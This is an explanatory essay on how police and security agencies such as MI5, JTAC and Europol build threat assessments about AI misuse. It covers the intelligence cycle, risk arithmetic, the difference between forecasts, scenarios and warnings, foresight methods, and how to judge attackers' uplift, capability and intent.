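# How Police and Security Agencies Turn Forecasts about AI into Threat Assessments

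## What a threat assessment is and who writes one

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who or what could cause harm, how, and how likely the harm is. Police forces, security services and specialist government centres write them about terrorism, organised crime, hostile states and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They write for people who must act, such as a chief constable deciding where to put officers or a minister dividing a budget.

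Threat assessment methods mostly developed around threats that leave a record. An analyst who writes about car bombs can count past attacks, read the case files and ask what has changed since. AI threats often have no such record. On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave his yearly public speech on threats to the country. *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (Reuters, 2026) reports him saying that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. But the greatest worry about misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this has not happened yet.

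Suppose an analyst has to brief a police chief next week on a feared kind of attack involving AI. The analyst has forecasts, some from serious people, and test results from AI laboratories, but no past attack of that kind to study. The chief has to decide whether to train anyone or buy anything, and being told that such an attack is possible will not help with either decision.

### From a question to a decision

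Agencies produce assessments through a routine called the intelligence cycle. The College of Policing's *Intelligence cycle*, part of the official professional guidance for British police, describes it stage by stage.

The process begins with direction. The force's lead for intelligence decides a control strategy, which sets the force's priorities, and intelligence staff turn the strategy into intelligence requirements. A requirement records what the force does not know, what kinds of information might fill the gap, and how likely that information is to be useful. At this stage, a chief's general worry about AI has to become a question that someone can research, such as "Will fraudsters in this region use cloned voices against elderly residents on a larger scale within two years?"

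Collection comes next. Some information arrives through ordinary patrols or from the public. Staff gather the rest under a collection plan, in which they list sources and deadlines and justify the methods as necessary and proportionate. The sources range from neighbourhood watch groups and internet research to phone data and informants. Staff then store and organise the material (collation) and check whether each item is reliable, valid, relevant to the question and linked to anything else (evaluation). Analysts work out what is happening and what might happen next, and suggest possible solutions. The finished product goes to those who need it, and staff record who received it and why. Everyone who handles it is supposed to keep checking that it is up to date.

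In a British force, the strategic tasking and coordination group then decides what goes into the control strategy. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management* lists what the group works from: the evidence in the strategic assessment, the analysts' recommendations, and scores from MoRILE, a scheme for ranking risks. The control strategy produces new requirements, and the cycle starts again.

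The College accepts that the order of the stages may change in practice. New Zealand Police, whose version has eight parts, let experienced staff shorten the cycle when time is tight.

Intelligence is hard to collect on a threat that has no cases, because no informant can report a plot that nobody has begun. The analyst has to rely mostly on open-source material such as forecasts, company reports and academic experiments. The College warns that such material may be inaccurate or unreliable and tells staff to corroborate it from a different source. This is difficult with AI forecasts because several may rely on the same few test results and agree for that reason alone. The guidance also says staff should submit information that serves a policing purpose even if it answers no current requirement. That rule matters more than usual here, because the first real case of a new AI-assisted crime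 may well appear as an odd detail in a report about something else.

### Years, months and named plots

Assessments differ in how far ahead they look and which decisions they inform. A strategic assessment covers years and informs budgets, laws and large purchases. An operational assessment covers months and informs deployments, such as which summer events need equipment to detect drones. A tactical assessment concerns a named plot or suspect, and covers what the person can do and how soon. These categories vary between organizations. The College of Policing, for instance, names only strategic and tactical requirements, and puts both investigations and operations under the tactical heading.

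*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in autumn 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is a public strategic assessment that describes current trends in AI-enabled attacks and projects them to 2028. The NCSC judges, for example, that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI-enabled tools to exploit known weaknesses in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. That judgement is paraphrased from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive at a London defence think tank.

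That sentence gives a date, a likelihood, an action and a target. This is enough for a minister deciding whether to pay to replace old systems, but a water company's security manager would also want to know which attackers, which systems and how many intrusions count as "at scale". The manager needs an operational assessment, which requires details that the strategic one does not contain.

The same fact can also matter more at one level than at another. If a suspect has asked a chatbot to help plan a route around a venue's cameras, the investigating team may have grounds to act quickly. For a strategic analyst, the same conversation is a single, weak data point because it does not show that the chatbot's answer was any good.

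### Who writes them

The UK's central body for assessing terrorist threats is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which the government founded in 2003. MI5's *Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre* describes it as the country's independent authority for all-source terrorism assessment, which combines secret intelligence, police information and public material. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. JTAC sits inside MI5 and reports to MI5's director general, but makes its judgements independently. This independence matters because MI5's own investigators have a stake in how serious the threat looks. MI5 also houses a centre for threats from states and an AI Threat Assessment Centre, announced in October 2026.

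Police write their own assessments. Local intelligence units cover a force's area, regional units cover crime that crosses force boundaries, and the National Crime Agency handles much serious and organised crime at national level. Europol, the European Union's police agency, combines information from member states and publishes regular reports on terrorism and organised crime.

The American counterpart to JTAC is the National Counterterrorism Center. American policing is spread over thousands of local departments, so passing judgements down to them takes considerable work. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team, which brings together the Center, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and state, local, tribal and territorial staff, does part of that work. Its *Terrorist Use of AI to Facilitate Fraud Requires Adaptability* (2026) is a typical unclassified paper for public safety staff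 and private firms who may come across fraud that uses generative AI and funds terrorism.

### What a national threat level says

The assessment that most people have seen is a single word. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* gives the British scale. "Low" means that an attack is highly unlikely, "moderate" that it is possible but not likely, "substantial" that it is likely, "severe" that it is highly likely, and "critical" that it is highly likely in the near future. JTAC sets the level. Channel 103, a Jersey radio station, lists what the centre weighs:

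- current terrorist activity, compared with events in other countries and with earlier attacks;
- what the terrorists are capable of, and the methods they may use;
- their aims, and the targets they would consider;
- how close an attack might be.

The UK's terror threat level was "severe" in September 2026, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026). JTAC had raised it that spring after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in north London, Heffer reported in *How the UK's terror threat levels work*.

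A threat level of "severe" means that a terrorist attack somewhere in the country is highly likely. MI5 calls this a "broad indication". It does not specify a place, target or method, or how many people might die. It covers only terrorism, so a wave of AI-assisted fraud would not change it. The government's guidance page *Terrorism and national emergencies* states that threat levels do not expire. Only "critical" refers to time, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether a given level was right.

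The threat level has also changed little. According to Channel 103, it has mostly stood at "severe" since the government first published it in 2006 and has never dropped below "substantial", so the public has only seen the top three of the five levels. For AI, the more serious limit is that JTAC gives heavy weight to past attacks and known groups, and can account for a method nobody has yet used only through a judgement about capability. A chief therefore cannot learn from the level whether AI has changed anything.

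### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

Analysts try to distinguish "threat" from "risk", though officials often use the words interchangeably. The *Risk Lexicon*, the US Department of Homeland Security's official dictionary of such terms, defines a threat as a person, entity, action or occurrence with the potential to do harm (DHS, 2010). A vulnerability is a feature that leaves a target open to that harm. A consequence is the effect of the event, such as deaths or lost money. Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, and it depends on both likelihood and consequences.

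To calculate with these words, analysts narrow them. For a deliberate attack, threat becomes the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, given the adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability becomes the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, from the training material of the US emergency management agency, gives the usual way of combining them:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

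In an example from DHS, there is a 5% chance that someone attempts an attack on a site. Guards fail to stop it 10% of the time, and security equipment fails 30% of the time. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. The chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. If a successful attack would kill 200 people (a figure added here for illustration), the expected loss is 0.3 deaths.

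The same arithmetic shows why AI threats are hard to assess. Suppose AI helps attackers defeat the equipment, so that it fails 60% of the time instead of 30%. The chance of a successful attack doubles, to 0.3%. But if the analyst cannot tell whether the chance of an attempt is 1% or 20%, the chance of a successful attack could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.6%, even at the original 30% failure rate. That twentyfold range is much larger than the doubling caused by AI. Good laboratory work on what AI can do may therefore leave the final figure almost as uncertain as before, because most of the uncertainty is in the chance of an attempt.

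DHS accepts that the first term generally can't be estimated precisely from past frequency when an event is new or rare, such as a catastrophic terrorist attack. Analysts can still use subjective probability, a person's degree of belief given the evidence. An analyst who knows a group's strategy and abilities might put the chance of an attack within five years at 10%. That number is legitimate, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and so is the result of multiplying it by the other two numbers.

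Multiplying the probabilities to get 3% in the example works only if the guards and the equipment fail independently. An attacker who used AI to plan a way past both at once would break that assumption. If whatever beat the guards always beat the equipment too, the figure would be 10%. DHS also notes that when human will is involved, an event's probability may depend on its consequences, since a target can attract an attack because the damage would be great. Attackers may also move on when they meet a barrier, which DHS calls threat shifting. For example, if one government building is protected, they may pick its neighbour.

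The framework still has uses. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it "philosophically suitable" for breaking risk into parts. The committee wrote, however, that risk is *a function of* threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is a weaker claim than that risk is their product, and a safer one for AI. The three terms make a good checklist, because an analyst who uses them has to say whether AI is expected to make attacks more frequent, more successful or more deadly. DHS itself suggests that, given the uncertainties, comparing risks with one another may help decision makers more than a figure in dollars or lives.

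### AI agents, misuse and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A chatbot answers a question, but an agent built on the same model can search the web, write and run programs, and send messages until it finishes the task or fails. This matters to police because one offender can get more done without accomplices.

AI misuse means a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to write fraudulent messages or plan an attack. The intent is human, so the usual questions about an adversary's aims and abilities still apply. The analyst also has to estimate uplift, the extra ability the person gains from AI compared with what was available without it.

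Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, distinguishes AI that people use to make weapons or mount cyberattacks from AI that pursues its own goals. McCallum's speech covered both. On AI that pursues its own goals, Constantin quotes the remark that history has given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are".

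### What the public gets to see

Most threat assessments are secret. MI5's *Threats and Advice* states that the majority of the service's work is secret and that it shares information with the public "where necessary". Even a published assessment may rest on material that its readers cannot check. The NCSC says its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Readers usually cannot tell how much each source contributed to a particular judgement.

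McCallum's statement about terrorists and AI is typical of what reaches the public. It establishes that some have tried to use AI. Press accounts of the statement do not report how many cases there were, or whether AI made any of the plotters more dangerous than a search engine would have made them. A police chief would ask for those facts first, and MI5 may well have them.

Public versions also serve as risk communication, which DHS defines as an exchange of information that may aim at "affecting risk perception" and equipping people to act, as well as improving their understanding. The speeches fit that description. techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, a trade body's summary of McCallum's October 2025 speech, records that he warned about future risks from autonomous AI systems and encouraged organisations to take official security advice. A year later, the Council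 on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* interpreted the next speech as a call for a response from the whole of society, and approved of that call.

A statement meant to persuade can still be true, and a security service has good reason not to be caught exaggerating. But the purpose affects which evidence the statement includes. A speaker who wants companies to tighten their defences will choose vivid cases and leave out the plots in which AI was no help. Secrecy can instead make a warning understate the threat, since the service may be unable to reveal the most alarming evidence without exposing a source. An outside reader therefore cannot correct for the slant by discounting every public warning.

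## How a forecast differs from a scenario, a warning and a threat assessment

The head of MI5 was giving a warning when he said his greatest worry about AI misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons. Press accounts of the speech include no probability or date, and a warning doesn't need them. A planner makes a mistake by reading a warning as a forecast, or by treating a scenario written for a training exercise as a judgement that the events in it will happen.

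The differences are easiest to see through a single example. *Artificial Intelligence in Cities* (Fricke and Townsend-Drake, 2025), a report for the Counter Terrorism Preparedness Network, which advises city authorities, discusses "swatting". This means making a hoax call about a serious crime to send emergency services to an unsuspecting victim. In a February 2023 case at Boulder Valley School District, the hoaxer used an AI-generated voice with AI-generated gunshots in the background. Fricke and Townsend-Drake fear swatting on a larger scale, with automated calls drawing responders to one part of a city while a real attack takes place elsewhere. The four statements below are all about that fear, and their details are illustrative.

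A forecast gives an event, a probability and a date.

> There is a 10% chance that a British or American police force will confirm by the end of 2028 that attackers used AI-generated calls to draw responders away from a terrorist attack.

Anyone can check on 1 January 2029 whether the forecast event happened. That one result won't settle whether 10% was the right estimate, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But if a forecaster gives 10% to a hundred separate events and forty of them occur, the forecaster is bad at estimating probabilities. A planner can use the estimate to compare this danger with others, but an investigator can do little with it because it doesn't identify a person or group.

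A foresight scenario describes a possible future in order to test a plan.

> On a Saturday evening in 2029, the control room takes 300 calls in four minutes about a gunman in a shopping centre. Every voice is synthetic. Eight kilometres away, two armed men walk into a concert hall.

The writer does not claim that this will happen, so the scenario would not be proved wrong if 2029 passed without it. It can still be a bad scenario if the phone system could never put through so many calls, or if the control room already knows what it would do and learns nothing. The people who can act on it are those who run exercises and write plans. They might ask how many vehicles the duty officer would hold back, and who would make that decision.

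A warning tells people that harm may be coming and that they should do something about it.

> Control rooms should expect AI-generated hoax calls and should decide now how they will verify them.

A warning can be a false alarm, which wastes effort and reduces trust, or it can come too late. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was justified, because acting on it may prevent the threat. For example, control rooms that follow advice about hoax calls may deter the hoaxers. The people warned can reasonably take precautions that need little time or money, but a warning is a poor basis for expensive ones because it usually doesn't indicate how likely the threat is.

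A threat assessment is about particular actors.

> Two groups in this region have made hoax calls, and one of them has bought voice-cloning software. We judge it unlikely that either will combine such calls with an attack in the next six months. Our confidence is low because we have only one source.

In a threat assessment, the analyst can be wrong about what the groups have, what they want or how likely they are to act. The reasoning can also be poor even if the six months pass without incident. A chief can use the assessment to decide whether to put investigators on the group that bought the software or ask for a second source first.

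The assessment contains a rough forecast ("unlikely" within six months), and its author may have used scenarios to think about what the groups could do. One document can contain all four kinds of statement, and its title is only a partial guide, so readers have to work out which kind each sentence is.

### How "may be" became "will be"

A statement can easily change type, as happened with a much-repeated number about AI. In 2022 Europol published a report on deepfakes, which are fake images, video or sound made with AI. Harrison's *Experts* quotes the report as saying that experts estimated "as much as 90 percent of online content may be" synthetic by 2026, but its headline dropped the caution and said that 90% "Will Be" AI-generated.

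Three years later, Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) described the figure as Europol's own estimate of what "would" happen. Fricke and Townsend-Drake changed the claim further, writing that Europol estimated that "90% of social media content will be synthetically generated". They attributed unnamed experts' estimate to Europol, presented an upper limit as a flat figure, and narrowed the claim from all online content to social media. A Europol official was among their report's contributors and reviewers, but this did not prevent the errors.

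The original line is nearly impossible to score because "as much as 90 percent may be" is compatible with 89%, 24% or 3%. The firmer version can be tested, at least for text on web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for errors in AI-detection software. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, far too slowly to come near 90% by December.

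That still does not settle the matter for social media, or for images and video, which Europol's definition of synthetic media included. Even for text, the result depends on what is counted. Axios reported an analysis of 65,000 web addresses by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, which found that AI and humans were producing roughly equal numbers of new articles in 2025. That finding is compatible with the figure of about a quarter of all pages, because one covers only new articles and the other covers all pages. A forecaster has to state which quantity they mean before the forecast date arrives, and none of the versions in circulation did.

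### Horizon scanning, Delphi rounds and scenario building

*AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, a study by Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti presented in June 2026, distinguishes prediction, which means planning for the single most likely outcome, from foresight, which means exploring several possible ones. This is a little unfair to forecasters, who can assign probabilities to many outcomes. The more useful difference is that foresight teams usually don't assign probabilities.

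Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of change. The team fixes a subject and a period, chooses where to look, collects items and discards those that are irrelevant or poorly sourced. It then searches the rest for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of possible change, and for wild cards, which are unlikely events that would matter a great deal. Helgeland and colleagues searched two academic databases for work published from 2020 to 2025 on AI and cyberattacks. They found 305 records, kept 127 after reading the titles and 47 after reading the abstracts, and ended with 18 studies.

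A scan like this can draw attention to a danger before anyone has suffered from it, but it misses whatever its sources leave out. Helgeland and colleagues included only papers in English, and none of those would describe a criminal method that no academic has written about. Finding a signal also does not show that it is growing.

Delphi is a method of questioning experts in rounds. A facilitator puts the same question to each expert separately, collects their answers and reasons, and sends everyone a summary, which is anonymous so that the most senior expert doesn't determine the group's answer. The experts can then revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle.

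Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI-generated calls will overwhelm a city's control room by 2028, and they answer 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 70%. The median, or middle answer, is 15%. The expert who said 70% used to run a control room and explains that most control rooms cannot filter calls in bulk. In the next round the answers are 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 60%, and the median rises to 25% because the others have learned from that explanation. But if the final report gives only the median, the minister who reads it will not know that the one person with direct experience still puts the chance at 60%. Experts may also move towards the median simply because it is the middle answer.

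Scenario building turns this material into accounts of possible futures. In one common version, the team starts with a decision, lists the forces that could affect it, and picks the two that are both important and hard to predict. For the control room, these might be whether criminals can easily get voice software without safeguards, and whether phone companies can prove where a call came from. Each question has two possible answers, which combine to give four scenarios. The team writes a short account of each and tests the existing plan against all four. A rule to keep some vehicles in reserve may help in every scenario, while expensive voice-detection equipment may help in only one. Finally, the team picks observable signs, called indicators, that would show which scenario is developing.

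People can use scenarios to rehearse and to find plans that work in only one future. But the team that writes them leaves out most of what it knew about likelihood, and every driving force except the two it selected.

The *Strategic Risk Analysis Report* (2024) from Frontex, the EU's border agency, combines a risk analysis with four scenarios: best case, worst case, baseline and hybrid threat. A hurried reader will probably mistake the baseline for a forecast.

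Institutions often combine the techniques. The Joint Research Centre (2024), the European Commission's science service, used weak signals to write "snapshots of the future", sorted the risks into ten clusters (one is called "End of dominance of humans") and ran a Delphi exercise. In its later workshop guide, *Explore the futures* by Muench, Asikainen and colleagues (2026), participants write a news article from the future. They also draw a Futures Wheel, a diagram with a change at the centre, its consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in further rings. Writing mock news is a good way to make people think concretely, but it also produces text that looks like a report of a real event.

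Foresight teams usually mean something weaker by "validation" than forecasters do. Helgeland and colleagues wrote three attack scenarios and asked experts in interviews whether the scenarios were plausible. Such interviews can catch technically implausible details, but they cannot show that an attack will happen. The overall goal of foresight work at the EU's drugs agency, EUDA, is preparedness. By that standard, a scenario succeeds if it leaves the people who worked through it better prepared.

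### The Unmanned Future(s)

On 8 December 2025 Europol's Innovation Lab, which follows new technology for European police forces, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a 48-page report on drones, robots and other unmanned machines. The report mixes evidence about current crime with fiction set in 2035, which makes it hard to classify.

The Lab has an established method for producing such reports. Europol's *Facing Reality*, its 2022 report on deepfakes, drew on workshops, desk research, material from partner organisations, consultation with experts and the Lab's own foresight work. A later Europol plan for the Lab made software for technology scanning, monitoring and foresight a priority. Europol's announcement of an earlier foresight report, preserved in RIPE's *New report triggers discussion about innovation and strategic foresight in EU policing*, attributed the disruption to the way new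 technologies combine. The robot scenarios probably came from a similar process. They certainly follow the same logic, in which someone takes the drones used in the war in Ukraine, adds better AI and cheaper parts, and asks what a gang would do with them.

Hart's *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* describes the results, in which criminals hijack care robots in homes and hospitals to spy on families, manipulate victims or groom children. Terrorists attack cities with swarms of drones, possibly scavenged from war zones, and gangs use drones to fight over territory. The police struggle to tell whether a robot has misbehaved by accident or on purpose. A seized robot might "record, steal, destroy or escape" once inside the station.

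Stevens (2025), in *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia' within decade*, quotes a passage about unrest in city centres, where "bot-bashing" ranges from graffiti to arson. In this future, a hospital robot gives a patient the wrong medicine, the error becomes a national scandal, and populists call on governments to "put people first". Officers carry "RoboFreezer guns" and throw grenades that open into nets.

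The evidence about the present is much plainer. The Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* reports a finding that drone use has increased around European infrastructure, especially airports, and that drone pilots sell their services online. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) adds that Europol regards 2022 as a turning point for organised crime's use of unmanned systems, and that the police still have little ability to counter it on a large scale. These claims are about what has already happened, so evidence can show them to be false.

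Much of the press conflated scenarios with forecasts. Telegrafi's *Europol warns* called Europol's report a "future forecast report", and Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* referred to "predicted scenarios". Stevens wrote that the report "predicts" attacks on critical infrastructure by extremists with pocket-sized AI drones. Hart called the report's contents "predictions" despite telling readers that Europol had framed it as foresight.

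Europol replied that it was "not predicting the future", To Vima reported. In the fuller version that Hart quotes, a spokesperson said the agency had tried to "anticipate plausible future scenarios that enable us to make more informed decisions today". This is a fair account of what scenarios are for. But Europol chose a specific year, wrote in the present tense and put a police agency's name on the cover, so it should have expected the headlines.

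Europol's reply also means it has to defend its claim that the scenarios are "plausible". Denis Niezgoda, chief commercial officer of the robotics company Locus Robotics, disputed that claim. He said that technical and regulatory barriers stood in the way of the more extreme scenarios by 2035, and that he did not believe robots would "erase work". Niezgoda has a commercial reason to play down unrest over lost jobs, but Europol still needs to answer his point about the date, because a scenario that cannot happen by 2035 is a poor test of a plan for that year.

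Martim Brandão, a roboticist at King's College London, told Hart that blackmail or surveillance through hacked home robots was plausible because the robots are numerous and depend on the internet, and similar incidents have already occurred. He was less confident about scavenged drones and violence against machines, and knew of no evidence for either. Giovanni Luca Masala, a roboticist at the University of Kent, said the spread of robots would depend on cost, the market and mass production as well as technology, but he agreed with Europol's overall recommendations.

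Masala's position makes sense because most of the reported recommendations do not depend on the robots imagined for 2035. Europol wants police agencies to decide how they will respond to unmanned systems, and wants more training and better equipment. Drone smuggling already justifies these steps. A police force considering special weapons against rogue care robots should wait, because only the fiction supports buying them.

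### What the published briefings cover

The table sorts selected public documents by what they mainly contain. It includes two Europol threat assessments for contrast. Fortune (2025) quotes the organised crime assessment on voice cloning and live deepfakes, and Digital Watch's *Europol's IOCTA 2026 shows growing cyber threats across Europe's digital landscape* summarises the cybercrime assessment. The UN entries are two guides from 2021 by the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute.

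| Briefing | Main type of product | Time horizon | AI scenarios or threats covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europol, *The Unmanned Future(s)*, 2025 | Foresight scenarios, with evidence on current crime and recommendations | 2035 | Hijacked care robots, drone attacks, gang use of drones, unrest over automation |
| Europol, deepfakes report, 2022 | Technology and foresight report | Mostly the present, with one estimate for 2026 | Synthetic media and its effect on policing |
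| Europol, organised crime assessment, 2025 (in Fortune) | Threat assessment | Current and emerging crime | Fraud, extortion and identity theft with cloned voices and deepfakes |
| Europol, cybercrime assessment, 2026 (in Digital Watch) | Threat assessment | Current crime | AI as a driver of the scale and sophistication of cybercrime |
| Counter Terrorism Preparedness Network, 2025 (Fricke and Townsend-Drake) | Warning and planning advice | No fixed date | AI-generated swatting, drones, hacked driverless vehicles, corrupted training data, propaganda, AI "insiders" |
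| MI5 director general's speech, October 2025 | Warning | No fixed date | Autonomous AI systems |
| MI5 director general's speech, October 2026 | Warning, with some facts about current cases | The present and an undated future | AI-assisted attack planning, biological weapons, AI smarter than people |
| UN, *Algorithms and Terrorism*, 2021 | Scenarios, expert survey and guidance | No fixed date | Cyberattack on a government and its vaccine, drone-swarm killing, fake passports for bombers |
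| UN, *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence*, 2021 | Guidance for police and counterterrorism agencies | The present and near future | Police use of AI to predict attacks, spot radicalisation and moderate content |

Nobody could score the scenarios as forecasts, because Europol's have a date but no probability and the UN's have likelihood ratings but no date. Fricke and Townsend-Drake come close to a forecast when they write that new kinds of attack using AI have been slow to appear but "will increase". But they give no quantity or deadline, so almost any outcome would fit the claim.

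They are more useful when they rank dangers. They consider low-tech attacks with knives, guns and explosives more likely than attacks that depend on AI. Hacking a driverless car takes advanced skills and resources, so they treat it as a much less immediate threat than swatting. A city with time for only one training day can use this ranking to decide what to train for. They also advise cities to choose indicators of terrorist AI use, watch for new developments and hold regular exercises with AI in the scenario.

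### Does UN guidance make exceptional powers look normal?

Scholars in critical terrorism studies, which examines how institutions come to define something as a threat, have a more basic objection to the UN guides. They argue that the guides use speculation to construct "AI-enabled terrorism" as a threat, which helps to justify exceptional powers. They also say the guides treat a lack of evidence as a reason for alarm, and then present the response as a technical matter for experts when it ought to be a political choice. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

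In 2021 the UN bodies acknowledged that terrorist groups had not directly used AI to improve an attack. That was a fair description then, but it is now out of date. Fricke and Townsend-Drake cite a foiled 2021 plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, which the would-be assassin had discussed with a chatbot, and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, where the sheriff said ChatGPT had helped a man build the device. MI5 has since reported attackers using AI in their planning. The UN was right to expect some use of AI, though none of these cases resembles a drone swarm. But its reasoning was weak, because it treated the absence of cases as a sign of danger.

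The critics also say that the guides present terrorist use of AI as inevitable. The guides lean that way without quite asserting it. In one passage, a good example for the critics, the question is "whether – or perhaps better when" AI will become a terrorist tool. Another passage calls it prudent to assume that terrorists know about the technology, despite finding no concrete evidence that they are interested in it. But the UN also wrote that whether AI is the future of terrorism "remains to be seen".

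The complaint about false precision is better founded. The UN asked 27 participants at its expert meetings how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously. 44% said "very likely", 56% said "somewhat likely" and nobody said "unlikely". These percentages make the opinions of 12 and 15 people, whom the UN bodies had invited to discuss the subject, look like measurements.

The experts also rated the likelihood of three fictional attacks out of 5. Fake passports that help bombers reach a capital scored 3.8, a cyberattack on a government and its vaccine 3.1, and a drone swarm that kills an activist 2.8. These scores are not probabilities, and no future event could show them to be wrong. The critics treat the scores as a way of making the threats look real. However, the experts were not simply endorsing the most frightening story, since they gave the most spectacular scenario the lowest score,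 which is below the midpoint if the scale starts at 1.

The last step, from imagined attacks to exceptional powers, has the least support. The critics point out that the guides describe human rights concerns as challenges for authorities to "overcome" and stress that governments may limit most rights. But the guides also include the usual legal conditions that a limit must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and they express doubt that algorithms can predict much about what a particular individual will do. The critics rely on a close reading of two documents and do not claim to show that the vision has become established practice. Showing that the guidance had legitimised a power would take evidence such as a minister citing it in a debate, or an agency using it to win a budget or a law. The critics' reading gives good reason to look for such cases, but it does not include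 any.

The UN bodies anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that where evidence is absent, "only through speculation can adequate levels of preparedness be ensured". This is largely right for emergency planning. A control room needs to decide how to handle a flood of synthetic calls before it faces one, and the exercise needs an invented case because there is no real one to copy. If the attack never comes, the city has spent a day on the exercise and probably has a better call-handling plan.

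The same defence does not apply to surveillance. A police force might use the swatting scenario to request the power to record and analyse every emergency caller's voice. This would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong and continue after the exercise ends, and the scenario contains no evidence about any actual group. To justify the request, the force needs a threat assessment covering who would make the calls, how likely they are to do so and why a narrower measure would fail.

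Imagined cases can also mislead by what they leave out. Brandão's main complaint about *The Unmanned Future(s)* was that Europol considered how criminals might exploit the weaknesses of home robots but not how the police might do so. He told Hart that police and intelligence agencies worried him more than terrorists did. A planning team could partly answer this objection by adding a scenario in which police officers misuse the robots.

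## Judging terrorist use of AI by capability and intent

In threat analysis, a scenario becomes a threat when somebody has the capability, intent and opportunity to carry it out. Capability covers skills, tools, money and people. Intent is what an actor wants to do and is willing to risk. Opportunity is access to a target, and to whatever the attack requires, when nobody is in a position to stop it.

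The same actor must have the capability, the intent and the opportunity. Suppose researchers show in a laboratory that they can take over the steering of a driverless car. A foreign intelligence service might be able to do the same but have no wish to run over shoppers in Leeds. A local extremist might wish to do that but lack the skill, and he could rent a van instead. If Leeds has no driverless cars, neither has the opportunity. The laboratory result may be sound, but the analyst still has no threat to report to the chief constable.

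AI can affect both capability and intent. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because anyone can want to cause mass harm but planning it takes knowledge. If so, a tool that supplies knowledge removes the more important obstacle. But capability and intent also affect each other. Someone who believes a chatbot will get him through the difficult parts may attempt an attack he would otherwise only have daydreamed about, even if the chatbot's help is worthless.

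### Uplift and its baseline

An analyst can only measure uplift against a baseline, which is what the actor could have done without AI. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) uses ordinary public sources, such as a web search, as the baseline. An answer provides uplift if it moves someone towards an outcome they could not otherwise have reached as quickly or reliably, or at all, so a confident but wrong answer provides none.

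The uplift a chatbot gives an actor depends on what he can already do without it. Suppose that planning some task takes ten steps, and that a beginner with a search engine can manage four of them. With a chatbot he manages six, so his uplift is two steps. A veteran of an armed group who can already manage nine steps, and still manages nine with the chatbot, gets no uplift. In a briefing, the claim that a model "provides uplift" is therefore incomplete without a description of the actor.

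A court document may reveal little about how much AI added to a suspect's capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) reports that after a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, investigators alleged that the main suspect had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build an explosive device. To estimate the uplift from ChatGPT, an analyst would need to know what the suspect got from it that he could not have got from YouTube.

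### Better attacks or more attempts

Suppose people in one country attempt 20 terrorist attacks a year and 5% succeed, which gives one successful attack a year. AI could raise that figure to 1.5 in two ways.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| AI makes attackers more competent | 20 | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| AI leads more people to try | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
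| Both | 30 | 7.5% | 2.25 |

If attackers have become more competent, the police face the same number of suspects, but each one is more dangerous. They would want to intervene earlier and learn which part of preparing an attack AI makes easier. If AI mainly helps attackers study their targets, money should go to protecting sites. If more people are attempting attacks, the police have ten more plots a year to find. They then need more investigators, more staff to sort tip-offs, and more work to turn people away from violence before they start planning.

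A chief can't tell from the number of successful attacks which change has happened, and may not even be able to tell that anything has changed. About 26% of years would have two or more successful attacks at the old rate, compared with about 45% after either change, so one bad year is weak evidence. Failed and foiled plots are more informative because there are more of them. If more people are trying, failures should rise from about 19 a year to between 28 and 29. If attackers are only more competent, the number of failures hardly changes, and investigators have to examine the quality of the plots instead.

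In practice, the extra people whom AI encourages may be less able than the rest. If their ten attempts succeed only 2% of the time, the total is 1.2 attacks a year. Conversations with a chatbot can also leave evidence. If that evidence helped police stop more plots, so that only 3% of the 30 attempts succeeded, the country would have 0.9 attacks a year, fewer than before AI.

### Why sceptics expect modest changes

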